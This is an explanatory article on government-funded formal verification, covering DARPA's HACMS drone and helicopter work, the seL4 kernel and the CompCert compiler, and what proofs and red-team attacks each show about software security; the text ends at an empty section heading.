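# What government-funded programs showed about verified software under attack

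## Proofs, memory safety and red teams

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program or design meets a written specification in every case the mathematical model covers. A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. Since about 2010, public agencies have paid researchers to build software and hardware using this and related methods, and have then funded attacks on the results by skilled people or other machines. The most prominent is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its projects have included a drone, a helicopter, memory-safe processors and contests between bug-finding programs.

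These projects produce two kinds of evidence, proofs and attacks. A proof covers every case within a model of the machine. Attackers work on the real machine, but their results cover only what they tried in the time they had. A routine of a few lines is enough to show the difference.

### A message and a 64-byte buffer

A drone receives messages by radio, and a routine copies each one into a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for the purpose. This buffer holds 64 bytes. Each message includes its own length, a number from 0 to 65,535. If the programmer forgot to check that number against the 64-byte limit, a 200-byte message fills the buffer and overwrites the next 136 bytes of memory. This is a buffer overflow. The *Secure by Design Alert* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued with the FBI in February 2025 lists corrupted data, exposed secrets, crashes and the running of unauthorized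 code as possible results. In the terms of *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a DARPA program on secure vehicles, the missing check is a vulnerability, and an attack that uses it is an exploit.

If a tester sends a program messages of 0, 1, 20, 63 and 64 bytes and all five arrive intact, the test shows only that one build of the program delivered those five messages on one machine. It doesn't show what would happen with a message of 65 bytes. The tester could quickly try every length here, but not all possible contents, since a 64-byte message can take 2^512 different values. In a real program, the outcome also depends on what earlier messages left in memory. An overflow may even go unnoticed if nothing reads the damaged bytes until later. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs, covers more cases but still only a sample of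 them. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence.

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. If the programmer writes the same faulty routine in ordinary Rust, a memory-safe language, a 65-byte message makes the program stop with an error before it can access neighboring memory. This protection holds for messages of any length and content. The guarantee is narrow, however, because stopping counts as safe behavior even when a drone in flight may need the program to keep running. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) notes that Rust's guarantees exclude logical errors and, in release builds, integer overflow (arithmetic whose result is too large for the space reserved for it). Within blocks marked "unsafe", programmers must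 check the memory-safety rules themselves. CISA adds that developers can switch the protection off in some languages, and that writing one part of a product in a safe language does not fix unsafe code in its other libraries.

**A proof of the bounds.** The programmer now corrects the routine. If the length n is greater than 64, it refuses the message. Otherwise it copies byte i of the message to position i of the buffer, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The specification requires that, for every message, the routine write only to positions 0 to 63. The proof has two cases. If n > 64, the routine writes nothing. If n ≤ 64, every write goes to a position i for which

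0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1 ≤ 63.

That covers all possible messages at once. For a real program, the argument may run to thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in arguments that long. They therefore write it in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Coq (now called Rocq) or Lean. A small trusted program in the assistant checks every step, which makes the result a machine-checked proof.

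The specification in this example is weak because a routine that throws every message away also satisfies it. A stronger one would add that, when n ≤ 64, the first n bytes of the buffer equal the message afterwards and all other memory is unchanged. It would also say that a refused message changes nothing. A proof of functional correctness shows that a program does everything its specification requires on every permitted input.

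Even then, nobody has shown that the drone should obey the message. A stranger's 20-byte command to stop the motors fits in the buffer, passes the tests, and violates neither memory safety nor the property that was proved. To exclude it, someone has to write down a further requirement, for example that the drone act only on messages bearing the operator's credentials, and prove that the software meets it.

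Designers sometimes get the specification wrong. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a prepaid electricity meter whose makers protected the value stored in each payment token but not the tariff, so a token with a false tariff could keep a meter running almost for ever. A proof that the stored value was safe would have been correct but of little use to the electricity company. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on a project in which AI agents built verified checking programs, reports that reviewers found real defects in the specifications, some of which were in the published standards the specifications were based on. No proof can settle whether a specification is adequate, so people have to read it and compare it with what they want.

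### What a proof takes for granted

The proof about the buffer holds in a model where the buffer has 64 bytes, the compiler translates the routine faithfully, the processor follows its manual, and no other part of the program changes the length halfway through. A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for a security property to hold. Much of the work in verification is reducing this base, which can never be eliminated. After its proofs, the project in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* still trusted the core of the Isabelle proof assistant and its code generator, two compilers, the front end of another verification tool, and parsers (routines that read input) that no human had examined.

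A mathematical proof cannot show that a model matches the real machine. Herley and van Oorschot make this point about deductive systems in general in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), where they argue that how well a model matches reality has to be determined by observation. Fisher and colleagues likewise warn that results about verified software apply only if the assumptions hold, and that the guarantees may be weaker than the user needs.

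DARPA's publicity has been bolder. According to *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a proof that software does what it should and nothing it should not "implies someone cannot hack it". That inference holds only if the specification is complete and the trusted computing base has no faults, so the more careful 2017 wording is a better guide to the cases.

### From type systems to interactive proof

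Formal methods differ greatly in the effort they require and the strength of the guarantees they provide. Fisher and colleagues plot one against the other, showing that methods requiring more effort provide stronger guarantees. They acknowledge that the graph is notional, but the order of the methods is informative.

Type systems are among the verification methods that take the least effort. They are the rules by which a compiler rejects programs that confuse one kind of data with another, and they work on programs of any size. Static analyzers, which examine code without running it, can also take little effort to use. Facebook's Infer examined a proposed change to the company's mobile apps in less than ten minutes, and developers had to deal with its findings before the change went in. The tradeoff for this speed was that Infer proved only the absence of two kinds of fault, null pointer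 exceptions and resource leaks.

Model checkers explore the states that a system can reach and look for one that breaks a stated rule. If they find one, they print the steps that lead to it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted the method to design distributed systems because people have poor intuition for one-in-a-million events, which happen every second at Amazon's scale. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and Donaldson describes several decades of techniques that delay this growth but do not eliminate it. Semi-automatic tools require more work from the programmer, who annotates the code with conditions that an automatic solver then tries to prove. These tools can be fragile, and renaming a variable may be enough to make a finished proof fail.

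Interactive proof is among the most labor-intensive verification methods. A person guides the proof and a proof assistant checks it, which can establish full functional correctness. In 2017 this took PhD-level expertise and could handle programs of roughly 100,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues collected figures from several projects, including a 407-line cryptographic routine that needed 14,400 lines of proof and a 100-line checker for a browser sandbox that needed 10,000 lines and just under two person-years. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler were also verified this way.

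Verification takes so much effort that nobody verifies everything. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the components that protect all the others, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography.

AI has since reduced the work that verification takes. Donaldson, who spent years on formal methods and then turned to fuzzing because it scaled, says language models became much better at writing formal proofs in late 2025. The models don't have to be trusted, because an ordinary proof checker checks their proofs. Model checking also takes less work now. *Specula* (2026), which describes an autonomous system for applying model checking to existing code, reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. But making proofs easier to produce does not strengthen a weak specification, and a proof guarantees only what its specification states.

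### Why an attacker differs from bad luck

As Fisher and colleagues observe, traditional certification of safety-critical software assumes random and independent failures, whereas security has to assume an informed adversary who drives the system into its failure modes. Multiplying small probabilities, the usual defense against accidents, gives little protection against someone who chooses the inputs. Suppose one message in a billion, chosen at random, triggers a flaw in the drone's software. At a thousand messages a day, the flaw would appear about once in 2,700 years. A safety engineer might reasonably accept that risk, but an attacker who has read the source code can send that message first.

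Anderson and Needham described the task as programming Satan's computer, in contrast to Murphy's, on which things merely go wrong. Their evidence came from cryptographic protocols, the exchanges computers use to identify each other. These consist of about two to five messages, and experts had studied them closely. Yet one published protocol contained a serious flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham co-wrote, contained one that went unnoticed for seventeen. They mainly recommended being explicit about the goals and starting assumptions.

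A threat model records assumptions about what an attacker knows, can access and can do. HACMS, the program that Fisher and colleagues describe, assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had complete knowledge of the design and all the source code but no physical access to the vehicle. It focused on remote attacks because one attacker can repeat them against many vehicles at once.

In such a list, assumptions about what attackers can do carry different risks from assumptions about what they cannot do. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a single successful attack exposes a mistake about what attackers cannot do, but no observation can show that they lack an ability the defender credits them with. Assuming they have the source code may therefore waste some effort, but it leaves the guarantee intact. The guarantee can fail if attackers can do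 something the list rules out, and a capable attacker will look there, "outside" the model as Herley puts it.

### How much a failed attack is worth

A red team is a group of people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. If they succeed, the system was insecure under those conditions, but if they fail, there may have been nothing to find or they may have missed it. Herley argues that observation can never show a system to be secure.

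A failure is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the team was to succeed if a usable flaw existed. Call that chance p, and let q be the probability, before the test, that such a flaw exists. After a failed attack the probability is

q(1 − p) / (1 − qp).

Start from even odds, q = 0.5. A team with a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw lowers the probability to about 9 percent by failing. A team with a 10 percent chance lowers it only to about 47 percent. Nobody knows p exactly, but several facts about a test push it up or down:

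- **Time.** The HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment. An afternoon at a conference is worth much less.
- **Access.** A team with source code and design documents can spend its time on attacks. A team with only a radio link spends much of it working out what it is attacking.
- **Skill.** The best sign of skill is a success elsewhere. Before the HACMS researchers changed anything, the red team attacked the original vehicles and demonstrated serious vulnerabilities in all of them, which gives its later results something like a control.
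- **Reward.** Experts put their hours where the hours pay. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, accepts the argument of the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that most software owed its protection to the scarcity of such people. A system that nobody found worth attacking has passed no test.
- **Scope.** A failure counts only for what the rules allowed. Six weeks of remote attacks provide no information about someone with a screwdriver.

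Evidence from red teams also weakens over time. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, scores a possible attack partly by the time and expertise it would take. Sistany observes that certifiers revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks begin to take less time or expertise. AI systems that find vulnerabilities have reduced both. A red team's failure in 2015 is therefore weaker evidence about attackers in 2026 than it was about attackers in 2015. A proof does not weaken in this way as long as its assumptions still hold.

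Proofs and red-team tests complement each other as evidence about verified software. A proof rules out a class of flaws within its model, so a competent red team will spend its time on the specification, the trusted computing base and the limits of the threat model, which the proof does not cover.

### How DARPA runs a program

The United States created DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Its budget for fiscal 2024 was $4.1 billion. The agency has no laboratories or test facilities of its own, according to the National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005). It contracts research out to companies, universities and other organizations, which it calls performers. A program manager conceives each program, chooses its direction and oversees the work. Programs last three to five years on average, according to *our research*,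 an archived DARPA page from 2016. The agency then moves its money elsewhere.

Like many programs, HACMS ran in phases with a test at the end of each. After each of its three 18-month phases, the performers had to deliver working vehicles to the red team, which checked whether they still functioned as intended and how hard they were to break into. Separating builders from attackers matters because people who have spent 18 months on a design tend to share its assumptions. The attackers are only partly independent, though, because DARPA pays both sides and has an interest in the outcome.

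The same arrangements affect what outsiders can learn. DARPA places no publication restrictions on fundamental research, but its *Structured for innovation* lists the performance of military systems among the information the agency may withhold. Once a program closes, its manager and support team usually move on, and DARPA warns that they may not be available to answer questions. The strength of a red-team result for an outside reader then depends on how much the participants published about the test.

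## The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Two pieces of verified software helped persuade DARPA that HACMS, its program on secure vehicles, was worth funding. NICTA, a publicly funded Australian institute, built the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory, devices and communication. INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, led the work on CompCert, a compiler that translates C source code into the machine code that a processor runs. A fault in a kernel or compiler can invalidate a proof about any program that depends on it.

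According to Fisher and colleagues, nobody could verify software complex enough to be useful before the seL4 and CompCert projects. They credit the change partly to faster processors and better tools, and partly to researchers' decision to write code and proof together instead of verifying finished code. Automatic solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true, had also improved. On the same 2011 machine, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, while the best solver from 2011 took about 40 seconds.

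### Capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel. It provides threads, separate memory spaces, message passing and a few other mechanisms, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Suppose a drone runs two such programs on it. Component A receives radio messages, and component B controls the motors. A has to pass commands to B but has no other business with it.

A program on seL4 can act on an object, such as a thread or a piece of memory, only if it holds a capability for that object. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a capability combines a reference to one object with a set of rights over it. In the drone, program A holds a capability to send messages to an endpoint, an object through which threads communicate, and program B holds a capability to receive from it. Program A holds no capability for B's thread or memory,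 so the kernel blocks any attempt by A to stop B or overwrite its data. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, which programs cannot access.

Programs can pass capabilities to each other, which makes it hard to see who might eventually gain access to what. In *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, Heiser (2019) counts more than 50 capabilities in a trivial system of two communicating programs. A real vehicle has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities.

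### From specification to machine code

The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does. An executable model adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. If Beh(X) is the set of all possible behaviors of X, the proof of functional correctness establishes that

Beh(C code) ⊆ Beh(executable model) ⊆ Beh(abstract specification).

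The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification forbids. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows, never uses memory it has already released, and never crashes. The team finished the proof on July 29, 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the Isabelle proof assistant's marker for a theorem that still lacks a proof.

However, a processor runs machine code, so Klein and colleagues (2009) still had to assume that the compiler was correct. Researchers later built a tool that converts both the C code and the compiled kernel into a common mathematical form and uses automatic solvers to check that they match. This adds another link, Beh(machine code) ⊆ Beh(C code). The method, called translation validation, checks one output of a compiler and proves nothing about the compiler in general. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that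 two of the solvers provide less assurance than Isabelle.

The tool checks the machine code directly, which also removes a risk that a verified compiler might leave open. If a compiler and a kernel proof interpret C differently, each may be correct by its own definition while the combination fails. Nick Spinale, who is extending the tool with money from the seL4 Foundation, mentions this risk in *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*.

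### Three security theorems

A kernel can follow its specification perfectly and still be insecure if the specification itself is insecure, so the researchers proved three further theorems. Each refers to a policy that lists what every component, such as the drone's radio, may do to the others.

Authority confinement means that no component gains more authority than the policy predicts. If the policy does not let A write to B's memory, A never acquires that right, no matter how the programs on the drone pass capabilities around. Designers can therefore reason about the fixed policy instead of tracking capabilities as they change.

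Integrity means that a component can modify only what the policy allows, whether directly or through the kernel. A can change its own data and, by sending a message, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread, but nothing else. The policy permits A to send messages and the theorem does not cover their content, so the attacker can still tell B to stop the motors, and B has to check the command.

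Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn about another without permission. If the endpoint is removed, the policy permits no communication between A and B. Suppose B then holds a secret key. Under the theorem, A observes exactly the same things, within the model, in any two runs of the system that differ only in that key. This rules out both reading B's memory directly and learning about it indirectly through data that the kernel stores.

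The conditions for confidentiality are stricter than those for integrity. The version that NICTA (2013) presented required developers to turn off direct memory access by devices and the delivery of device interrupts. According to *seL4 Proofs*, the theorem also applies only between the kernel's scheduling domains, which are groups of threads that run in time slots fixed in advance. Until 2026, developers had to build a single timetable into the kernel for the system's whole life. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, added and verified a way to switch between several timetables, such as one for startup and another for normal operation.

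The designer also has to configure the system correctly. If they give one program the right to write to another's memory, seL4 will allow it.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as its formal model describes. They also assume the correctness of about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on Arm processors, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, and about 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. The kernel itself has about 10,000 lines of C. Researchers had proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct against a detailed specification, but that proof does not cover the present version.

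The proof also assumes that the kernel manages caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, correctly, and it makes assumptions about how the kernel's own use of virtual memory affects it. For virtual memory, the developers wrote down by hand the conditions that make their model of memory valid and then proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle cannot check whether they left out a condition.

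Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are a more practical difficulty. A network card might overwrite the kernel, so its driver has to be trustworthy even though it runs outside the kernel. Many processors have a unit that restricts such devices, but none of the configurations in seL4's *Verified Configurations* accounts for it.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem leaves out timing. Programs that take turns on a processor share its cache. If B's work displaces A's data, A runs more slowly on its next turn and can learn something about what B did. In the two runs with different keys, A would see the same data but possibly at different times. The proof cannot rule this out because its model is based on the processor's instruction manual, which specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes.

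Heiser, whose group at UNSW Sydney created seL4, proposes a defense called time protection. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the larger caches and clears the smaller ones, which it cannot divide, whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer after some programs than after others, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain. A proof would have to show that domains never share hardware state and that the kernel waits until a counter reaches the right value. Both are statements about stored data, which existing methods can handle.

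The hardware makes this difficult. In 2018, Heiser's group examined Intel and Arm processors and found state that software could not reset. In the abstracts for the September 2026 summit, Rob Sison of UNSW still describes the verification as under way, although a new approach has removed the main cause of conflicts with seL4's existing proofs. The group has also resumed work on a related problem, proving the kernel's worst-case response time. In 2019, the group's analysis of response times applied only to old Arm processors.

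### Coverage in 2026

Only some configurations of seL4 are formally verified. The table combines the list in *Verified Configurations* with later announcements by Proofcraft and a list of compilation proofs in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
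| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Proved | No proof listed | No proof listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, the last part in August 2026 | No proof listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Proved in June 2026 | No proof listed | No proof listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the fast path | No proof listed | No proof listed |

The fast path is an optimized route through the kernel for common messages. The x86 row matters most for servers and desktop computers, where x86 processors are common and seL4's guarantees are weakest. The proofs also have a gap for multicore processors. In April 2026, Proofcraft was extending them to a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

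Public agencies still pay for much of this work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the 64-bit Arm security proofs, Germany's Cyberagentur funds the multicore project, and DARPA is paying to bring the real-time proof to 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft announced the 64-bit Arm proofs over more than two years, starting with functional correctness in April 2024, followed by integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026.

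### Flaws outside the proofs

For some time, the serious flaws that seL4's developers announced were in configurations without proofs. The release notes for version 13.0.0 (2024) describe one that could crash the kernel on multicore Arm systems with virtual machines. The notes for version 14.0.0 (2025) describe another that had been able to crash x86 systems with virtual machines since version 4.0.0.

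In July 2026 the developers reported flaws that also affected verified configurations. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw on 32-bit Arm that let a program with enough capabilities crash the whole system. The flaw involved cache maintenance, which the proofs assume to be correct. It existed in every earlier version and affected the ordinary 32-bit Arm configuration, which has the most complete set of proofs. Systems built with seL4's two standard toolkits did not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it. A second flaw, of medium severity, let one thread overwrite a processor register belonging to another on some Arm systems. It involved switching between threads, which the proofs also assume to be correct. The release fixed a third flaw, in an unverified x86 configuration, that let a malicious virtual machine and its supervising program run their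 own code with the kernel's full privileges.

None of these flaws contradicts a theorem, and the published assumptions covered the areas where the two Arm flaws lay. But that is little help to a user whose drone stops working. The developers had reviewed the assumed code by hand, thoroughly by their own account, but missed the cache flaw. A list of assumptions shows reviewers where to look, but they can still miss flaws there.

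The developers found several of the other problems fixed in that release through proof work, as they extended verification to the real-time version. Later in 2026 they audited code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. In its announcement of version 17.0.0, the seL4 project thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues fixed in that version.

### What seL4 cost and what AI changes

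Heiser puts the proof from seL4's abstract specification to its C code at 170,000 lines and 11 person-years. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, so each line needed about 20 lines of proof. Connecting the abstract specification to the executable model took 8 person-years, and connecting that model to the C code took 3. Most of the labor therefore went into verifying the design rather than the C code.

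These figures leave out the security theorems and the check of the machine code. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 30 systems, puts the total effort of developing and verifying seL4 at 31.2 person-years. Heiser nevertheless argues that the kernel was cheap for the assurance it provides, estimating about $400 per line of code, compared with $1,000 for Integrity, a commercial high-assurance kernel, and $100 for Pistachio, an unverified relative of seL4. He has a stake in the comparison, but the order of magnitude shows why DARPA might regard verification as affordable for a small kernel and not for a whole operating system.

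AI systems can now do part of this work. In March 2026, Stepwise proved 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4*. Sledgehammer, the standard automatic prover in Isabelle, proved 40.3 percent, and two other systems based on language models each proved less than 8 percent. The percentage counts a short technical step the same as a difficult theorem. The seL4 team had also worked out beforehand which theorems the overall proof needed, so the result does not mean that AI could have done 77.6 percent of the original project.

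Larger AI verification efforts have so far addressed software other than seL4 and CompCert. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

### CompCert and why it cost less

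CompCert compiles almost all of the C language for several kinds of processor. It works in 20 passes, each of which translates the program a little further, through 11 intermediate languages. For every verified pass, the researchers proved that

Beh(output program) ⊆ Beh(input program).

The sets of behaviors matter because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" and the other "b", C allows either to run first, so the source program can print "ab" or "ba". The compiled program is allowed to have just one of these behaviors, but it must not print anything else. Therefore, if every behavior of the source program meets a specification, so does every behavior of the compiled program.

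The theorem doesn't make a bad program good. Compiled with CompCert, the drone's routine without a length check still overflows its buffer.

By 2016 the project had taken 6 person-years, including the writing of the compiler, and produced about 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. Part of the saving over seL4 probably comes from the division into passes. Heiser (2026) works with a model in which the cost of verification grows with the square of a system's size n. Splitting the system into k equal modules would then reduce the cost from n² to

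k(n/k)² = n²/k.

With 20 modules, the proof effort would fall to one-twentieth. Heiser calls this kind of estimate highly optimistic, because the modules need their own specifications, which add to the total. But a compiler can come much closer to that reduction than a microkernel, whose few functions depend heavily on each other. The CompCert team could prove one pass correct and move on to the next without having to return to it.

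The team also saved effort by writing the verified parts in Coq and having Coq generate the executable program from them. seL4's researchers had to prove properties of handwritten C code, but that work took only 3 of their 11 person-years, so it cannot explain the whole difference in effort. Generating the program this way also requires trusting Coq's generator, whose correctness has been proved only on paper. Coq's documentation warns that the translation can go wrong in some cases.

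Other parts of the compiler have no proof. Huang and colleagues list the preprocessor, which prepares the source text, some early simplifications of the program, and the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. A separate tool, Valex, takes the final file apart and compares it with CompCert's output. CompCert's developers also wrote the formal definitions of C and of the machine languages, and nobody can prove that these agree with what programmers and chip makers mean. Fisher and colleagues' statement that CompCert ensures "the absence of exploitable bugs in the compiler" is therefore too broad and holds only for the verified passes.

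Programs compiled with CompCert run 10 to 20 percent slower than those compiled with version 4 of GCC, a widely used free compiler, with optimizations turned on. Industrial users needed additions such as debugging information, and some had to rearrange existing code before CompCert could compile it.

### Random programs as a test of compilers

In 2011 Csmith's developers tested how much CompCert's proofs had achieved. Csmith fuzzes compilers by generating random C programs. The testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug, so the testers don't need to know the correct output in advance.

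Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler system. Its developers then used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, mainly the part that generates code, and found no bugs in the verified parts. A later tool, Orion, found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM combined and none in CompCert.

As with the HACMS red team, the testing's failure against CompCert is informative because it succeeded against other targets. The comparison still exaggerates what the proofs contributed, because GCC and LLVM optimize more aggressively and have more places where bugs can occur. CompCert might have had fewer bugs than either of them even without a proof, though it would be surprising if six years of processor time exposed none in an unverified compiler.

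## How HACMS rebuilt a quadcopter and a helicopter

The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler are single programs, but a vehicle runs dozens of programs that depend on each other. DARPA started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) to extend formal methods to whole vehicles. DARPA's *HACMS* describes the original plan, which was to develop tools that generate software from a formal specification, along with a machine-checkable proof that the software meets that specification. A major difficulty was making these proofs composable, so that engineers could combine separately verified components and still draw conclusions about the complete system.

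Work began in August 2012 and ended in April 2017, with one team for aircraft and another for ground vehicles. The air team's project had a budget of $18 million. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* lists its five partners and their roles. The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota worked on system design, the software company Galois on flight-control code, and NICTA, where seL4 came from, on operating systems. Boeing supplied a helicopter.

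### Two aircraft and three phases

The air team worked on two aircraft. One was a hobby quadcopter with open-source software, which every researcher in the program could inspect and change. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Only Boeing's engineers had access to it, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Little Bird. This arrangement also showed whether people who had not invented the tools could use them.

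The Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable and steers it, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The quadcopter originally had one computer, and the team added a second in Phase 2 to make it more like the helicopter. The table shows the main changes in each 18-month phase, as described by Fisher and colleagues and in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues.

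| Phase | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New operating system, flight software and radio software | seL4 underneath the old mission software |
| 2 | Second computer with seL4, plus unverified camera software on Linux | New code for part of the mission software |
| 3 | Complete architecture model, geofencing | New code for part of the flight software, geofencing |

### An architecture that tools can check

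The method had four parts. The first was a model of the architecture, which lists the aircraft's components, the data they exchange and the computer each one runs on. The engineers wrote the model in AADL, a design language that describes a component's connections and timing but not the code inside it.

A tool named AGREE then checked the components' contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Suppose that in a drone, component D decrypts radio messages and passes them to component C, which sends commands to the flight computer. In the model, C has no other input, and the flight computer takes commands only from C. D guarantees that it passes on only messages with the operator's credentials. C assumes that its messages have those credentials and guarantees that it sends a command only in response to a message. Let A_C be C's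 assumption, G_D and G_C the two guarantees, and G the requirement that the flight computer receive only the operator's commands. AGREE would have to prove that

G_D ⇒ A_C and G_D ∧ G_C ⇒ G.

Neither step depends on the internal details of D or C, which is why the analysis can handle large systems. If a designer later connects the camera directly to C, the first step fails, and AGREE produces an example in which a message without credentials reaches C.

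However, AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their guarantees. Engineers have to support those guarantees by other means, such as model checking or testing. If a bug makes D accept forged credentials, the drone will follow an attacker's commands even though the proof about the design is still correct.

On the Little Bird, the team used AGREE to check how several ground stations share control of one aircraft. Under the NATO standard STANAG 4586, stations can have different levels of authority, and setting a new course may require a different level from operating the camera. The team verified in the model that the aircraft never acts on a message from a station whose level is too low.

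A second tool, Resolute, builds assurance cases, which are arguments that support each claim with smaller claims or evidence. In an example from Cofer and colleagues, the claim is that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. One branch of the argument concerns the encryption algorithm, and for the other, Resolute traces every route a command could take through the architecture. Resolute rebuilds the argument whenever the architecture changes. It can also handle claims that are hard to formalize and combine different kinds of evidence, so its arguments are not necessarily proofs.

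### Components in Ivory

Programmers usually write this kind of software in C or C++, which are not memory-safe. Galois designed a replacement, Ivory, whose compiler produces restricted C code for small processors. Hickey, Pike and colleagues explain in *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* that every array in Ivory has a fixed length, which is part of its type. An index into a 64-byte message buffer, for example, has a type whose only values are 0 to 63, so the program cannot use it to write past the end of the buffer. Ivory also excludes null pointers and pointer arithmetic, and it automatically inserts checks for arithmetic overflow and division by zero.

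Galois then built Tower, an extension of Ivory for describing tasks and the channels between them. Tower generates both the code that connects the tasks and an AADL model of the system, so programmers do not have to maintain the two separately. By 2014 the autopilot had 30 tasks and 47 channels and compiled to 48,000 lines of C. Building the autopilot had taken 22 engineer-months, after 14 spent on the two languages. By DARPA's count, the team eventually rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines.

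*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that Ivory, without further verification, provides assurance that a program will not crash, but not that it is functionally correct.

### Different operating systems for different computers

Both mission computers ran seL4 to isolate their components. The quadcopter's flight computer was a microcontroller without hardware memory protection, so no operating system could stop a faulty task from overwriting another's memory, and isolation there depended on Ivory. The team used eChronos, a small real-time operating system from NICTA, and had verified properties of its code by model checking in February 2014.

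The hardware in the Little Bird's flight computer required VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system. VxWorks was not formally verified, but Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world. The flight computer's protection from remote attackers therefore depended on the mission computer passing on only legitimate commands.

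### From the model to the running system

The fourth part of the method was to generate the final system from the model, because a programmer writing it by hand might connect two components that the model keeps apart. The team's Trusted Build tool read the AADL model and produced the operating system's configuration, the schedule and the code that components use to communicate.

On seL4, the CAmkES platform translates a design's components and connections into kernel objects and capabilities. It also generates Isabelle proofs about its output, one of which shows that the capabilities allow the same access between components as the connections in the design. If the design does not connect the camera to the link to the flight computer, the generated configuration gives the camera no capability for that link.

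The table lists the steps between the design and the aircraft, with the evidence for each. It combines accounts from *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* and from Cofer and colleagues.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The components' contracts imply the system's requirements | Automatic proof with AGREE |
| The components fulfill their contracts | Model checking or testing, with memory safety from Ivory |
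| Capabilities match the connections in the design | Machine-checked proof |
| The start-up program creates these capabilities | Machine-checked proof about a model of the program, not its code |
| The generated communication code works | Machine-checked proof for remote procedure calls only |
| seL4 enforces the capabilities | Machine-checked proof for some configurations |
| The rest of Trusted Build translates the model correctly | Mostly no proof |
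| Together, these results make the aircraft secure | Informal argument |

A remote procedure call lets one component use a function in another as if it were its own. Components can also communicate through shared memory or signals, which the communication proofs did not cover. A later DARPA project returned to the problem of unverified translation. Collins Aerospace's *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (2020) lists code generation from architecture models "with proof of equivalence" as one element of that project.

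The row about seL4 also has a gap. In 2018 seL4's proofs covered only 32-bit Arm processors, and the security theorems did not cover the version that supports virtual machines. The quadcopter had an Arm processor but ran its camera software in a virtual machine. If Boeing kept the Little Bird's original mission computer, which had an x86 processor, no seL4 proof covered the helicopter's kernel. Both designs depended on isolating the camera software, but the theorems about isolation apparently did not apply to the versions of the kernel that enforced it.

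### What the team proved about the quadcopter

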